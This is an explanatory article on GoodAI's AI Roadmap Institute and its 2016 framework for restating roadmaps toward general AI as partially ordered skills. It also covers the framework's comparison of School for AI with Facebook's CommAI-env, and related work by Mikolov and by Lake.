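# The AI Roadmap Institute's framework for comparing roadmaps toward general AI

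## What was the AI Roadmap Institute, and why compare roadmaps?

GoodAI, a research company in Prague, started the AI Roadmap Institute in 2016 as an initiative to collect and compare published plans for building general AI. It aimed to translate plans from different research groups into one common form so that readers could see where they agreed, where they differed and what they all left out. GoodAI's founder, the Slovak game developer Marek Rosa, set up the Institute with Jan Feyereisl, a senior research scientist at the company who became the Institute's executive director.

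General AI here means an AI system that can solve about as many kinds of task as most humans, and about as well. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), the source of GoodAI's vocabulary, uses the term "human level" while acknowledging that it is vague. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of problem. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives the classic example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not have worked on another problem without extensive reprogramming.

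A technology roadmap is a planning document that sets out the steps from where a technology stands to where its makers want it to be. Companies use such documents mainly to decide where to put their resources, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, and also to set targets and spot obstacles early. Their examples of successful users are Philips Medical Systems and the Semiconductor Industry Association. They add that roadmaps may be worth even more in general AI, where a good one could expose dead ends, let researchers compare alternative paths and give newcomers an overview. (Their reference for this is GoodAI's own framework, so it isn't quite a second opinion.)

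Roadmapping was hard to apply to general AI because an ordinary technology roadmap runs from a known starting point to an agreed result, and general AI had neither. GoodAI dealt with this by defining the goal in terms of what a machine must be able to do. It used "roadmap" to mean a partially ordered list of the skills a machine must acquire to reach human level.

### From an in-house plan to an institute

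Rosa began GoodAI in January 2014 as a project inside Keen Software House, the studio behind his successful game *Space Engineers*, and announced it on 7 July 2015. He invested 10 million dollars of his own money. Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1* introduced him as having a roadmap for reaching his goals in as little as ten years.

Rosa (2015) previewed the first version of that plan relevant to the Institute in *GoodAI*, posted on 15 December. It was a research roadmap for the company's next few months of work. The team had started from a set of simple games and puzzles, such as Pong, Breakout and Mastermind, and listed the abilities an agent would need to do well in them. For example, the agent should learn new things without erasing old ones, and learn some things from a single example. The team left language, reasoning and safety for later roadmaps. The roadmap did not cover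 other groups' plans, but one of its stated purposes was to unify the team's terminology so that its members could be sure they understood each other. Separate laboratories presumably needed shared terminology even more.

By the following summer, Rosa wanted to do the same for the whole field. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016), an interview of 20 July, he listed founding the Institute among his plans for the next two or three months. He sounded less sure twelve days later in *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016), where he wrote that the company, which he still funded and which by then had a team of 30 researchers, was "entertaining the idea" of an independent institute devoted to roadmaps. The same post then describes the Institute in the present tense, as if it already existed. Its main product would be a regularly updated visual summary of the field, ideally a single picture,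 that people of any technical background could read.

In the abstract of a talk for the 2016 Robophilosophy conference, Rosa repeated the ambitious promise of a single picture of all AI research, and extended the picture to AI ethics and safety. The framework, published on 3 November, mentions only a "comprehensible" visual summary. In *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, Rosa (2016) presented the framework together with the first public version of GoodAI's own roadmap, and said the company hoped to persuade others that big-picture thinking is important.

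GoodAI's events page says the Institute was founded on 8 December 2016, at a workshop on machine intelligence in Barcelona, but the workshop took place on Friday 9 December. It was held alongside NIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference. The workshop's programme, MAIN@NIPS's *Machine Intelligence Workshop @ NIPS 2016* (2016), schedules the whole event for that Friday and lists Rosa and Feyereisl from 11:00 to 11:10. *December 5*, a notice Rosa (2016) posted two weeks beforehand, also gives Friday as the day of the workshop, and invites anyone who wants to discuss the Institute to a party that evening.

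Some accounts of Rosa's career instead date the announcement to January 2017, which is probably when the Institute started operating. The framework's list of next steps schedules the Institute's first published comparison for the first quarter of 2017, and the bibliography describes the Institute as "to be launched". GoodAI's list of its own posts shows no launch notice in December or January, but by 19 February GoodAI was pointing readers to a guest post on the Institute's blog. So the founders introduced the Institute on 9 December 2016, and its public work seems to have begun early the next year, though no source gives an exact date.

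### The case for comparing

In those ten minutes, Rosa and Feyereisl presented a short position paper, *Consolidating the Search for General AI*. They claim that AI researchers, and the universities and institutes that employ them, mostly work within narrow limits. Specialisation, they argue, keeps researchers from considering the field as a whole, and this slows everyone down. New papers appear daily, faster than anyone can absorb them, and researchers who look beyond their own speciality find that other groups use different terms. As a result, nobody can easily say which problems on the way to general AI have solutions, which are open, and which ones two groups are working on under different names.

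The institute proposed mapping the roadmaps into a common representation, using terms that do not depend on any particular AI design. The resulting summary would show where roadmaps branch and converge, which stages still need research, and which skills and milestones are testable.

The claim about specialisation carries the most weight in this argument and gets the least support. Rosa and Feyereisl compare AI with the natural sciences, but they offer no case of an AI result that came late because researchers were too specialised. One could argue the opposite from the same period. The workshop's organisers opened their own call for papers by noting the recent successes of machine learning on specific challenges such as image classification and Go, which is to say the successes of narrow work. (They went on to say that machines still could not switch flexibly between tasks or learn a new skill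 from a few examples, so the evidence cuts both ways.)

The point about vocabulary is better supported, and GoodAI illustrates it, perhaps unintentionally. Most people would say that computers have solved chess, at least in the sense of beating the best humans. Rosa and Feyereisl consider it unsolved because they require a system to learn each new skill by building on skills it learned earlier, which Deep Blue did not do. Two groups could therefore agree on every fact about chess programs and still mark chess differently on their roadmaps. Without a glossary, a reader comparing those roadmaps would mistake a difference in the meaning of "solved" for a disagreement about progress.

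### Two categories of roadmap

GoodAI sorted roadmaps into two categories. Research and development roadmaps cover how to get to general AI. Safety/futuristic roadmaps cover how to keep humanity safe and what the years around and after the arrival of general AI might look like. The initiative's page on GoodAI's website, *AI Roadmap Institute*, lists both categories under a mission statement about "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence".

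GoodAI was writing both a research roadmap and a futuristic roadmap. The research roadmap covered the skills programmers would build into the system and those it would learn. The futuristic roadmap was to cover the risks GoodAI expected to meet and how it would reduce them, as well as society, the economy, ethics and the universe.

These are rather different kinds of document. A research roadmap in GoodAI's sense consists of skills, with one placed before another when the second builds on the first. A safety roadmap has to cover events and people's choices, such as which company builds general AI first and how a government responds. The framework's definition of a roadmap, as a partially ordered list of tasks through which an agent acquires skills, fits the first kind but hardly fits the second. Rosa and Feyereisl do not mention this mismatch, but it mattered later, when the Institute turned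 to the AI race, the competition to build general AI first, possibly at the expense of safety.

### An earlier attempt

Other researchers wanted a shared map before GoodAI did. In October 2009, a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville for an AGI Roadmap Workshop, which led to the article by Adams and colleagues. They wrote that, technical and theoretical problems aside, the greatest impediment to progress was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. Rosa and Feyereisl later made a quite similar diagnosis.

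Since they could agree on neither a starting point nor a precise target, they borrowed from human development and drew a chart with two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual ability, from the infant's senses and movements to the adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and through the tools of their culture. On this chart the group placed milestones that they called scenarios, each combining an environment with tasks to perform in it:

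- **General video-game learning.** A system learns to play many different games, including games its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls.
- **Preschool learning.** A robot or virtual agent shows roughly the abilities of a young child in a nursery, with blocks, balls and people to talk to.
- **Reading comprehension.** A system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and passes the assessments that children take.
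- **Story or scene comprehension.** A system retells a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or watches a cartoon and puts it into words.
- **School learning.** An agent joins a real high-school class through a virtual-reality interface and has to cope with the classmates as well as the textbook.
- **The Wozniak test.** A robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee, something Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted any robot would ever do.
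- **Nilsson's employment test.** A system can learn to do most of the work that people do for pay, a standard proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson.

Adams and colleagues announce seven scenarios but describe only the first six under headings of their own; Nilsson's test sits at the far corner of the chart as the destination. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, count it as the seventh, which makes the numbers work. (HLAI is human-level AI.)

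The chart places some milestones further along than others but shows no routes between them. Adams and colleagues defend this as a matter of principle. They wanted a map that all researchers could use, and any fixed order would favour one camp. Researchers who start from robotics tend to want perception and movement first and language later, while those who start from logic often prefer the reverse.

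Gruetzemacher and Paradice give a less favourable account, drawing on later books by Ben Goertzel, one of the article's co-authors. The organisers had hoped the group would agree on a path with step-by-step milestones. There were only 13 experts, all chosen because human-level AI was their main subject, but they struggled to agree on much because they tended to argue for the roadmap that suited their own research. The organisers afterwards compared the problem to a mountain with many possible ways up, where nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest. The two accounts are compatible, since failing to agree on an order would give the group a reason to conclude that it didn't need one.

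The lack of routes made progress hard to judge, though. A decade later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that up to half the milestones were arguably complete, but found it debatable how much real progress this represented.

Rosa and Feyereisl cite the 2012 article when they distinguish narrow from general AI, but leave it out of their survey of related work. The omission is unfortunate because their proposal offers a plausible answer to what went wrong in Knoxville. The Institute could take each group's plan as written, including its preferred route, and record the differences without needing 13 experts to agree. This works only if the language used to translate the plans isn't biased toward one route, and GoodAI's language puts skills in a partial order, which is itself an assumption about routes.

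### How independent was it?

It therefore matters who did the translating. The framework proposes an "independent" institute and calls it a step towards an "impartial" research organisation. The workshop paper reuses much of the same text but omits both words.

GoodAI's published team list has seven names under the company's own heading, including Rosa as founder, Feyereisl as executive director, two other research scientists, and GoodAI's chief operating officer and PR manager. Five outsiders are listed as collaborators and advisers: José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, who works on measuring intelligence in humans and machines; Julian Togelius and Brenden Lake, both of New York University; Ryota Kanai, who runs the company Araya; and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. These are serious researchers with no obvious reason to flatter GoodAI, but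 the list doesn't specify any powers for them. At least one of them, Lake, also had his own plan in the field. He was lead author on a paper about building machines that learn and think like people, which Rosa and Feyereisl name among the few existing "big picture" works.

The framework also sketches GoodAI's ideal staff structure. One of its five groups is an "internal roadmapping group" that would study roadmaps from inside the company and from the wider community, and compare new progress in the field. The Institute had nearly the same job. On this evidence, the Institute was a GoodAI project with outside advisers, and its founders hoped it would become independent. This arrangement was awkward because GoodAI's staff would be comparing other groups' roadmaps with their employer's, using their employer's terminology.

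## How did it propose to put different roadmaps into one form?

The Institute planned to collect published roadmaps, restate them in neutral terms, draw them in a common representation, and then mark the agreements, conflicts and gaps. Rosa and Feyereisl describe this procedure only briefly in the framework and spend far more space on vocabulary, which makes sense because restating somebody else's plan is the hard part.

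Even collecting the roadmaps wasn't simple. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), a paper on tracking and forecasting the field, mentions no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI because its author knew of none. Robotics had roadmaps, but they measured progress in different ways, divided robotics into different subfields, and often seemed to place milestones 5, 10 or 15 years out by intuition.

GoodAI proposed making skills the unit of every roadmap. The common form can show which skills each group thinks a machine needs, and in what order. GoodAI's definition of a roadmap doesn't include dates, so the form can't show that one group expects a skill in five years and another in fifty.

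### Skills, tasks and research problems

Rosa and Feyereisl think of intelligence as a search. An agent with a problem could try an enormous number of things, and they count as a skill anything the agent assumes about the problem that "narrows and diversifies" its search. A lock with a four-digit code, for example, has 10,000 possible settings, but a thief who assumes the code is the owner's year of birth has only about a hundred to try. That assumption is a skill in GoodAI's sense, although few people would call it an ability. The framework's synonyms for "skill" include heuristic, behaviour, strategy, algorithm and trick, and Rosa and Feyereisl say a skill can also be considered a bias.

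This broad definition makes translation easier because almost any entry in any roadmap fits it, from detecting an edge in a picture to understanding language. But because it covers so much, readers learn very little when something is called a skill. In the workshop paper a month later, Rosa and Feyereisl define a skill more narrowly, as an agent's ability to complete a task. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it excludes some things that the framework's definition includes. For example, many image-recognition networks have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. That assumption is a skill under the framework's definition but not under the workshop paper's, because it doesn't complete any task by itself.

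A skill is intrinsic if programmers build it in, and learned if the agent gets it from experience. Rosa and Feyereisl compare intrinsic skills to the general predispositions that evolution gave humans, who still have to learn most of what they know. They expect more built-in skills to make early learning faster but the resulting system less universal.

A learning task is a problem that helps an agent acquire a skill, or helps a tester check that the agent has it. In the framework's example, the skill is anomaly detection and the task is to spot a structure that doesn't match the expected one.

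Research problems are for people rather than machines. Researchers look at the tasks that the agent can't yet solve and ask what they would have to figure out. Solving a research problem produces at least one of these results:

- a changed architecture that can solve the tasks, which adds an intrinsic skill;
- a changed architecture that can learn to solve the tasks, which adds an intrinsic skill, a learned skill or both;
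- a changed curriculum from which the system can learn to solve the tasks, which adds a learned skill.

Suppose an agent can't sort blocks by colour. Programmers could write a colour detector for it, or improve its memory so that it can learn colours from examples. Its teachers could instead leave the program alone and add an easier lesson with only two colours. Three groups that each chose one of these solutions would publish very different plans, but the common form would show them as three answers to one problem.

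Finally, the skills form a partial order, meaning that some must come before others but not every pair has a fixed order. A child has to stand before she can walk, but she can learn to draw before or after either. Rosa had earlier described a stricter order, telling AI Business in July 2016 that "each skill depends on all preceding skills", which makes a roadmap a single line. Two groups whose single-line roadmaps list the same skills in different sequences always disagree, but with partial orders they disagree only when one group requires skill A before skill B and the other requires B before A.

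### GoodAI's own roadmap

GoodAI's roadmap was the main example of the form. Its Architecture Roadmap covers intrinsic skills and the design of the system, and its Curriculum Roadmap covers learned skills and the order in which to teach them. Effort spent on the system can save effort on teaching, and vice versa. According to the caption of the framework's diagram of this trade-off, some pairing of architecture and curriculum reaches general AI with the least total effort, though Rosa and Feyereisl have no method for finding it.

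They also divide development into five stages, in which an environment and a teacher work together to train the AI:

- **Stage 0:** nobody has written any code yet.
- **Stage 1:** the AI has learned nothing, but it has some very general intrinsic skills, such as the capacity to acquire skills gradually and reuse them.
- **Stage 2:** the AI learns simple general skills by copying a teacher, who corrects it with an error signal. These include a simple language and how the world works, but not specific facts such as the capital of the Czech Republic. The AI explores little on its own.
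- **Stage 3:** the AI learns complex and specialised skills, including reasoning. The teacher can now give most feedback in language, and the AI learns to explore efficiently.
- **Stage 4:** the AI reaches human level. It keeps learning in its free time and goes on improving itself, eventually beyond human abilities.

The stages are not described in equal detail. The move from stage 2 to stage 3 has a definite mechanism, in which spoken or written feedback replaces most of the hardwired signal. Rosa and Feyereisl admit they have no guarantee that the AI would keep working properly once that signal is gone. Between stages 3 and 4 they name no new mechanism, only a larger repertoire of skills. Anyone placing another group's plan on this scale would find plenty of detail about the early stages and very little about the later ones, where the difficult part presumably lies.

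GoodAI took inspiration from Piaget's stages of childhood when ordering individual skills. In Adams and colleagues' summary of those stages, language comes after perception and movement but before logic and number. GoodAI's stages don't match Piaget's one for one, and Rosa and Feyereisl don't explain how they turned his stages into a list of machine skills. They call the ordering current rather than final, and mention the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as another possible source. That theory arranges human abilities by how broad they are, which would give quite a different map.

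### The diagrams

The framework's overview diagram shows a feedback loop. A framework supplies definitions and principles, which a roadmap uses to set out a partially ordered set of skills that the system must either learn or have from the start. The Institute studies many roadmaps and their frameworks, and sends back comments on both. A comparison could therefore in principle lead GoodAI to change its vocabulary as well as its plan. Rosa and Feyereisl hoped to learn from this feedback, among other things, whether their notion of a skill is well enough defined and whether the ordering in their curricula is rich enough.

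Another diagram illustrates the Institute's own work of converting published roadmaps into a common representation, and uses GoodAI's framework for that representation.

The appendix contains an example roadmap, the first version of GoodAI's own. According to its caption, it is best viewed in colour, on a screen and zoomed in. This suggests that the chart is crowded and falls short of the single picture for everyone that Rosa had promised in the summer.

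Earlier, in August 2016, Rosa had announced that GoodAI's roadmap would consist of two maps, one for open problems and one for known and proposed solutions, with room for several branching solutions to each problem. When Rosa released the roadmap on 3 November, its two parts were instead architecture and curricula. On a later web page, *Roadmap*, GoodAI still describes its old roadmap as two maps, of problems and solutions, and dates its release to 2017.

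The two layouts are compatible, because every solution changes either an architecture or a curriculum. But the August version looks better for comparing groups. Two groups can agree on what is missing but disagree on what to do about it, and separate maps of problems and solutions would make this easy to see. The Institute partly kept this idea and planned to show problems together with any proposed solutions in its summaries.

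### A worked example

The following two roadmaps are invented for illustration and come from neither GoodAI nor the Institute. One group starts from perception and the other from language, and each lists three skills:

- **Perception first:** recognise objects → predict how objects move → understand instructions.
- **Language first:** understand instructions → reason from stated facts → recognise objects.

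Judging by the labels alone, both roadmaps include recognising objects and understanding instructions, but in opposite orders. The perception group leaves out reasoning from stated facts, and the language group leaves out predicting movement. Combining both roadmaps in one diagram makes the arrows run in a circle, so no single order can satisfy both groups.

Now suppose that the perception group has a robot in mind. To understand an instruction, the robot must hear "bring me the red cup", find the cup and bring it. The language group only wants a program that responds correctly to typed commands. A careful translator might decide that these are different skills with the same name. The roadmaps would then have only one skill in common, so they would no longer conflict. They could even be combined into a single plan: respond to typed commands, reason from stated facts, recognise objects, predict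 how they move, and then carry out spoken instructions.

The translator might have doubts about "recognise objects" too, since the language group's program could receive its pictures as a string of symbols. The possible results are:

| Labels that name the same skill in both roadmaps | Distinct skills in total | Shared skills | Conflicts of order | Skills missing from each roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
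| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only one of them | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The groups' plans are the same in every row. Only the translator's judgement differs, and it determines whether the comparison shows a disagreement, a division of labour or two unrelated projects.

Real roadmaps raise the same difficulty. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed teaching a machine through language first, in a simulated world made entirely of text. Mikolov and colleagues accept that this might hold the machine back in skills that people gain by looking around them. If it did, they would later add perception tasks, such as identifying shapes in images sent as streams of bits through the channel the machine already uses for language. A translator would have to decide whether this is the skill that a roboticist calls seeing. The translator also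 couldn't record that perception should be added only if its absence turns out to be a problem, because a partially ordered list has no way to mark a skill as conditional.

Rosa and Feyereisl's key questions for anyone building a curriculum include how to decide whether two problems are similar or different, but they left the answer to a separate guide that they planned to publish in 2017. Labels alone aren't enough to decide this. For example, a reader commenting on Rosa's release post asked about "Advanced mirroring of humans", apparently an entry in the roadmap, and wanted to know how an AI might understand or simulate human feelings. The phrase could equally mean copying what a teacher does, which is the subject of stage 2.

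Perhaps two labels name the same skill if success at the same tasks demonstrates both. This test works only when both systems can attempt the tasks. The program in the example has no camera or arms, so it can't try to fetch a cup. As Adams and colleagues point out, a task needs a context to be useful, which is why their milestones combine tasks with environments. The test therefore fails when the environments differ most, as they do between robotics and text, which is where a comparison would be most valuable.

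### Does the vocabulary favour GoodAI?

GoodAI said in August 2016, and again in the framework itself, that the Institute's common terminology would come from the framework. An obvious objection is that roadmaps written in GoodAI's terms will look better the more they resemble GoodAI's own.

Some of the vocabulary passes this test. In the invented example, a partial order expresses either group's sequence equally well. The distinction between intrinsic and learned skills also works for Mikolov and colleagues. They want their machine to start as a blank slate, so their list of intrinsic skills would be short.

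The definition of a roadmap accommodates different approaches less well, because Rosa and Feyereisl build gradual learning into it. A group that planned to train one large system on everything at once would have no sequence of skills to draw. In GoodAI's form, its plan would appear to be missing most of its stages, even if the plan worked.

Another weak point is that comparing two roadmaps shows what each lacks relative to the other, but not what both lack. To find those shared gaps, the Institute would need a list of requirements from outside the roadmaps, and GoodAI already had one. But GoodAI's early list came from simple games, so it would tend to include what a game-playing agent needs, such as predicting movement. One of Rosa's example requirements, "Generalization first, then specialization", is a view about the order in which an agent should learn rather than an ability, and a group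 could reasonably reject it.

The ordering inspired by Piaget has the same problem. Mikolov and colleagues write that they are "by no means trying to let our machines develop in human-like ways". If the Institute had arranged their skills by the stages of childhood, it would have changed their roadmap. Adams and colleagues had refused to order their competencies partly to avoid this.

In the caption to the diagram of the Institute's work, GoodAI answers the charge that it meant to impose its own form on everyone. The caption describes the representation shown as illustrative, "one of many possibilities", and gives the Institute's ultimate mission as finding the best one. The caption gives no criteria for comparing representations, and a robotics group and a language group would probably choose different ones. The reply also concerns the form of the drawing more than the terms in it. In the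 later workshop paper, Rosa and Feyereisl still promise a common terminology but no longer say that the framework will provide it. That may be a concession, or they may just have been short of space.

In the framework's section of self-criticism, Rosa and Feyereisl write that their ideas might not be compatible enough with other people's, which would limit cooperation unless GoodAI adapted. They worry that without a common representation for solutions, some might be impossible to compare or combine. They also ask what happens if agents with different structures discover skills in different orders, which is an awkward question for anyone who wants a map that doesn't depend on architecture. Finally, they admit that a task's complexity might be difficult to measure until someone works out the theory, which is a serious problem because complexity is supposed to help determine the order.

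GoodAI returned to the missing measure in August 2017. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, borrowed one from physics. They treat two histories of a process as equivalent if both lead to the same probabilities for everything that happens next, and they call each group of equivalent histories a causal state. If the process is in state $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its statistical complexity is

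$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i,$$

which is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone must store about the past in order to predict the process as well as possible. A fair coin has one causal state, because its past is no help in predicting it, so its complexity is zero. A light that strictly alternates between red and green has two equally likely states and a complexity of one bit. A learning task also responds to what the agent does, so Feyereisl and colleagues use a version that depends on the agent's inputs and take the highest value over all possible inputs. The result belongs to the task and not to any particular agent. They also suggest comparing the diagrams of causal states for two tasks to see how much structure the tasks share, which would at least give translators something better than labels to go on.

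This method improves on intuition but leaves much of the problem unsolved. Feyereisl and colleagues give only preliminary results for a number of tasks and leave the explicit calculation of complexity to future work. The method also needs a fully specified task, whereas most entries in a roadmap are phrases. It doesn't measure how hard a task is to learn, either. For example, a lock that always has the same four-digit code has a single causal state, and so zero complexity, but an agent that doesn't know the code may need thousands of attempts to open it.

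Feyereisl and colleagues use a separate condition, gradual learning, to test whether earlier tasks help with a later one. An agent meets it if it needs fewer steps to solve a task after solving earlier tasks than it would need without them. One could examine the conflict in the invented example this way, by training one copy of an agent on object recognition before instructions and another in the reverse order. But the number of steps depends on the agent as well as the tasks. One design might learn faster with perception first and another with language first, in which case both groups would have the right order for their own machines.

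## Which approaches did it compare, and what did it say they shared or lacked?

The workshop paper of December 2016 has a one-page appendix comparing two environments for training AI, GoodAI's School for AI and Facebook's CommAI-env. Rosa and Feyereisl offer it as a sample of the analysis that the Institute would do every day. (The Institute's blog also carried a post on roadmap comparison, which this account does not draw on.)

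An environment is software in which an agent practises tasks and takes tests. Rosa and Feyereisl observe that groups seldom publish roadmaps, whereas new environments were coming out increasingly often. School for AI and CommAI-env both had roadmaps behind them. The first put GoodAI's curriculum into practice, and the second grew out of the plan by Mikolov and colleagues for teaching a machine through language. The appendix is written in ordinary prose and doesn't list the skills in either roadmap or put them in a partial order, so it gives an idea of the questions the Institute would ask but doesn't test the common representation.

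### School for AI and CommAI-env

GoodAI released School for AI on 1 December, eight days before the workshop. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI Releases School for AI*, presented it as a place to teach an agent new skills and measure its performance. GoodAI's *Brain Simulator 0.6.0* (2016) lists two new two-dimensional worlds for it, the simple and highly configurable RoguelikeWorld and the more complex, continuous ToyWorld. A teacher designs a curriculum, trains the agent on it, and uses the results to improve both the curriculum and the agent. According to GoodAI's manual, *School for AI*, an agent normally passes a task by choosing the correct behaviour 20 times in a row.

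Facebook's system was only slightly older. InfoQ's *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook* (2016) covered the announcement in October and described a learner that receives tasks and earns a reward for every correct answer. *CommAI*, a short paper by its makers, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), explains that the learner cannot see anything. It receives one bit and sends one bit at each step, and has to discover for itself that the bits form letters and the letters form messages.

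Rosa and Feyereisl's assessment comes down to five points:

| | School for AI | CommAI-env |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Support learning for general AI | The same |
| Teaching method | Tasks of increasing complexity | The same |
| What the agent receives | A visual world | Messages from a teacher |
| Linking words to the senses | More direct support | Less direct support |
| Creating, measuring and ordering tasks | Some work published or planned | Not yet discussed, as far as they know |

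Rosa and Feyereisl call the two environments complementary because nobody had settled how much sensory grounding a system needs to understand language. Sensory grounding is the connection between a word such as "red" and the experience of seeing red things. "Complementary" is a generous term, since the two projects relied on different answers to the open question of grounding. Running similar tasks in both environments could have helped show which answer was better, but Rosa and Feyereisl don't propose this.

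The last row of the table shows the gap that Rosa and Feyereisl found. Any approach that relies on a curriculum needs a way to generate tasks, assess their complexity, and decide their order. Rosa and Feyereisl suspect that working in language will eventually make the last two harder. In a visual world, they argue, tasks have a natural progression because patterns can become steadily more complex. Experience in such a world will also bias how an agent later learns what words mean. An agent that has only read messages has fewer constraints on how it represents the world. They say this might lead to surprising insights, but would also make it harder for anyone else to judge how hard a task is.

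The comparison is rather lopsided on this point, since it names something missing from CommAI-env but nothing missing from School for AI. Rosa and Feyereisl cite four works that address the problem of tasks and their order, but two are GoodAI's own, and one of those was a curriculum guide that the company hadn't published yet. In the framework, a month earlier, they had admitted that they might not be able to measure task complexity either. Passing a task 20 times in a row shows that an agent has learned it, but not how hard the task was. Both projects therefore had the gap, though the appendix attributes it only to Facebook's.

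### Two outside works in the framework

The framework paper also discusses work by other groups, including two works that are close to being roadmaps. Rosa and Feyereisl give each only a few sentences in a survey of related research. These remarks shouldn't count as a formal comparison, because they don't translate the two plans into shared terms or identify where the plans conflict.

The first is the roadmap by Mikolov and colleagues, then all at Facebook's AI laboratory. They wanted a machine with two basic abilities, communication and learning, and designed a "kindergarten" for it. A scripted Teacher sets tasks in simple English for a Learner, which moves around a grid containing walls, water and objects such as apples. The grid exists only as text. If the Learner walks into a wall, it finds out because a message tells it so. (GoodAI's appendix mentions only messages from the teacher,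 but in the original plan the surroundings send messages too.)

The lessons build on each other. The Learner first earns rewards for repeating characters and words, then for issuing commands, such as moving forward. Next, it earns a reward only if the command has the intended effect, so a correct command blocked by a wall earns nothing. It then learns that "find an apple" means moving and looking repeatedly until an apple appears. Finally, it learns to ask the Teacher for directions, which is much quicker than wandering. Mikolov and colleagues would score a Learner by how many new tasks it completes in a fixed time, so memorising answers wouldn't help it much.

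Rosa and Feyereisl call Mikolov and colleagues' framework one of the more complete frameworks for building intelligent machines. They share its emphasis on gradual learning in a simplified world, but criticize that world as "significantly more limited" than School for AI because it has no visual input. Mikolov and colleagues left out visual input deliberately, writing that starting from video would require a lot of infrastructure and make even simple models slow to train. They did worry that using an artificial world at all might lead researchers to overrate some arbitrary problems and neglect others that are common in real life.

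The second work, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), proposes a set of ingredients for human-like intelligence but no curriculum. Two of the ingredients appear in infancy: intuitive physics, such as expecting a solid object to persist and not pass through another, and intuitive psychology, such as expecting people to have goals. The others include building causal models of the world, making new ideas out of parts of old ones (compositionality), and getting better at learning.

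Lake and colleagues base their case partly on a comparison between people and a neural network called DQN at the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN played for about 924 hours, against about two hours for a professional games tester, and scored less than 10% of the human level. Later versions reached 96%, but they also needed a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's co-authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the professional within 20 minutes. Lake and colleagues add that a person could immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would need retraining.

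Lake and colleagues agree with the objection that the people had a lifetime of experience and the network had none. Their point is that people never start from scratch, so a machine that learns like a person needs some equivalent of what people already know. They don't take a position on whether programmers should build that knowledge in or let the machine acquire it.

Rosa and Feyereisl summarise the argument fairly, listing causal discovery, grounding in physical laws, compositionality and learning to learn among the things Lake and colleagues consider vital. They also call it "a more philosophical discussion" of the limits of current methods, which understates how concrete the paper is. It includes two specific challenges, one of which is learning a new handwritten character from a single example. Still, the paper is not a roadmap, and it would have been awkward to put into GoodAI's form,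 which sorts skills into intrinsic and learned, because Lake and colleagues decline to say which their ingredients are.

The framework paper also doesn't mention that these two works disagree about which abilities should come first, though this is the sort of branching the Institute was supposed to find. Lake and colleagues write that children have intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and rapid learning before they master language, and that language builds on them. Mikolov and colleagues put language first and perception later, if at all. They pointed out the difference in 2015, when they noted that Joshua Tenenbaum, later one of Lake's co-authors, started from problems in naive physics.

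A careful comparison might have concluded that the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Lake and colleagues restrict their argument to AI that takes inspiration from human thinking, and say it has little bearing on other approaches. Mikolov and colleagues weren't trying to imitate children. Both groups also want a machine to combine old skills into new ones and to learn faster over time, and Lake and colleagues cite the Facebook roadmap for the idea that language helps with both. They say that the full project of building human-like machines "must have language at its core".

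GoodAI had a separate document on gaps in the field as a whole, written by Simon Andersson, one of its senior research scientists. According to GoodAI's blog index entry dated 2 February 2017, it identifies open problems in AI and gives a short overview of the greatest challenges and the current state of affairs.

### Is difficulty harder to judge in language?

GoodAI's claim that nobody had discussed the ordering of tasks for CommAI-env was slightly too strong even when GoodAI made it. Mikolov and colleagues had already written that it would be difficult to fix an order in advance using a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the learner. They proposed grouping related tasks into levels, as in a video game, and letting the Learner find its own way through each level, which is a partial order much like GoodAI's. They also held the opposite view to GoodAI's about vision, because they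 thought video would make it much harder to design related tasks in a controlled way and to define success.

A better answer came within weeks. In January 2017, Baroni and colleagues published CommAI-mini, a set of tasks for CommAI-env, and thanked Rosa, Feyereisl and the participants in the Barcelona workshop for feedback. Each task gives the learner a rule for strings of letters and asks it either to judge whether a string obeys the rule or to produce one that does. The recognition tasks come in four sets:

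- **One pattern.** If the rule is AB, then ABAB is correct.
- **Alternatives.** If the rule is AB or CD, the learner must keep two patterns in memory, and ABAB is still correct.
- **Combinations.** If the rule is AB and CF, both patterns must appear, so ABCFABAB is correct but ABAB isn't.
- **Exclusions.** If the rule is "not AB and anything", a string can contain anything except AB.

The order has a mathematical basis. For the first two sets, a learner needs only a lookup table of permitted patterns. For the others, it also needs a way to check which patterns have occurred. Formal language theory classes the second kind of problem as more complex than the first. Within a set, longer patterns and longer lists need more memory. In a fifth set, the learner produces strings instead of judging them. Baroni and colleagues expect practice at either task to help with the other, so neither has to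 come first.

So text can also have a natural progression, arguably a more exact one than pictures have. This weakens GoodAI's suspicion but doesn't refute it, because Rosa and Feyereisl said the difficulty would arise *eventually*, and these tasks are about as simple as language gets. The ranking is also based on the machinery needed to recognise a string, which may not match the effort needed to learn the rule. For example, a learner that sees only bits might spend most of its time discovering the alphabet.

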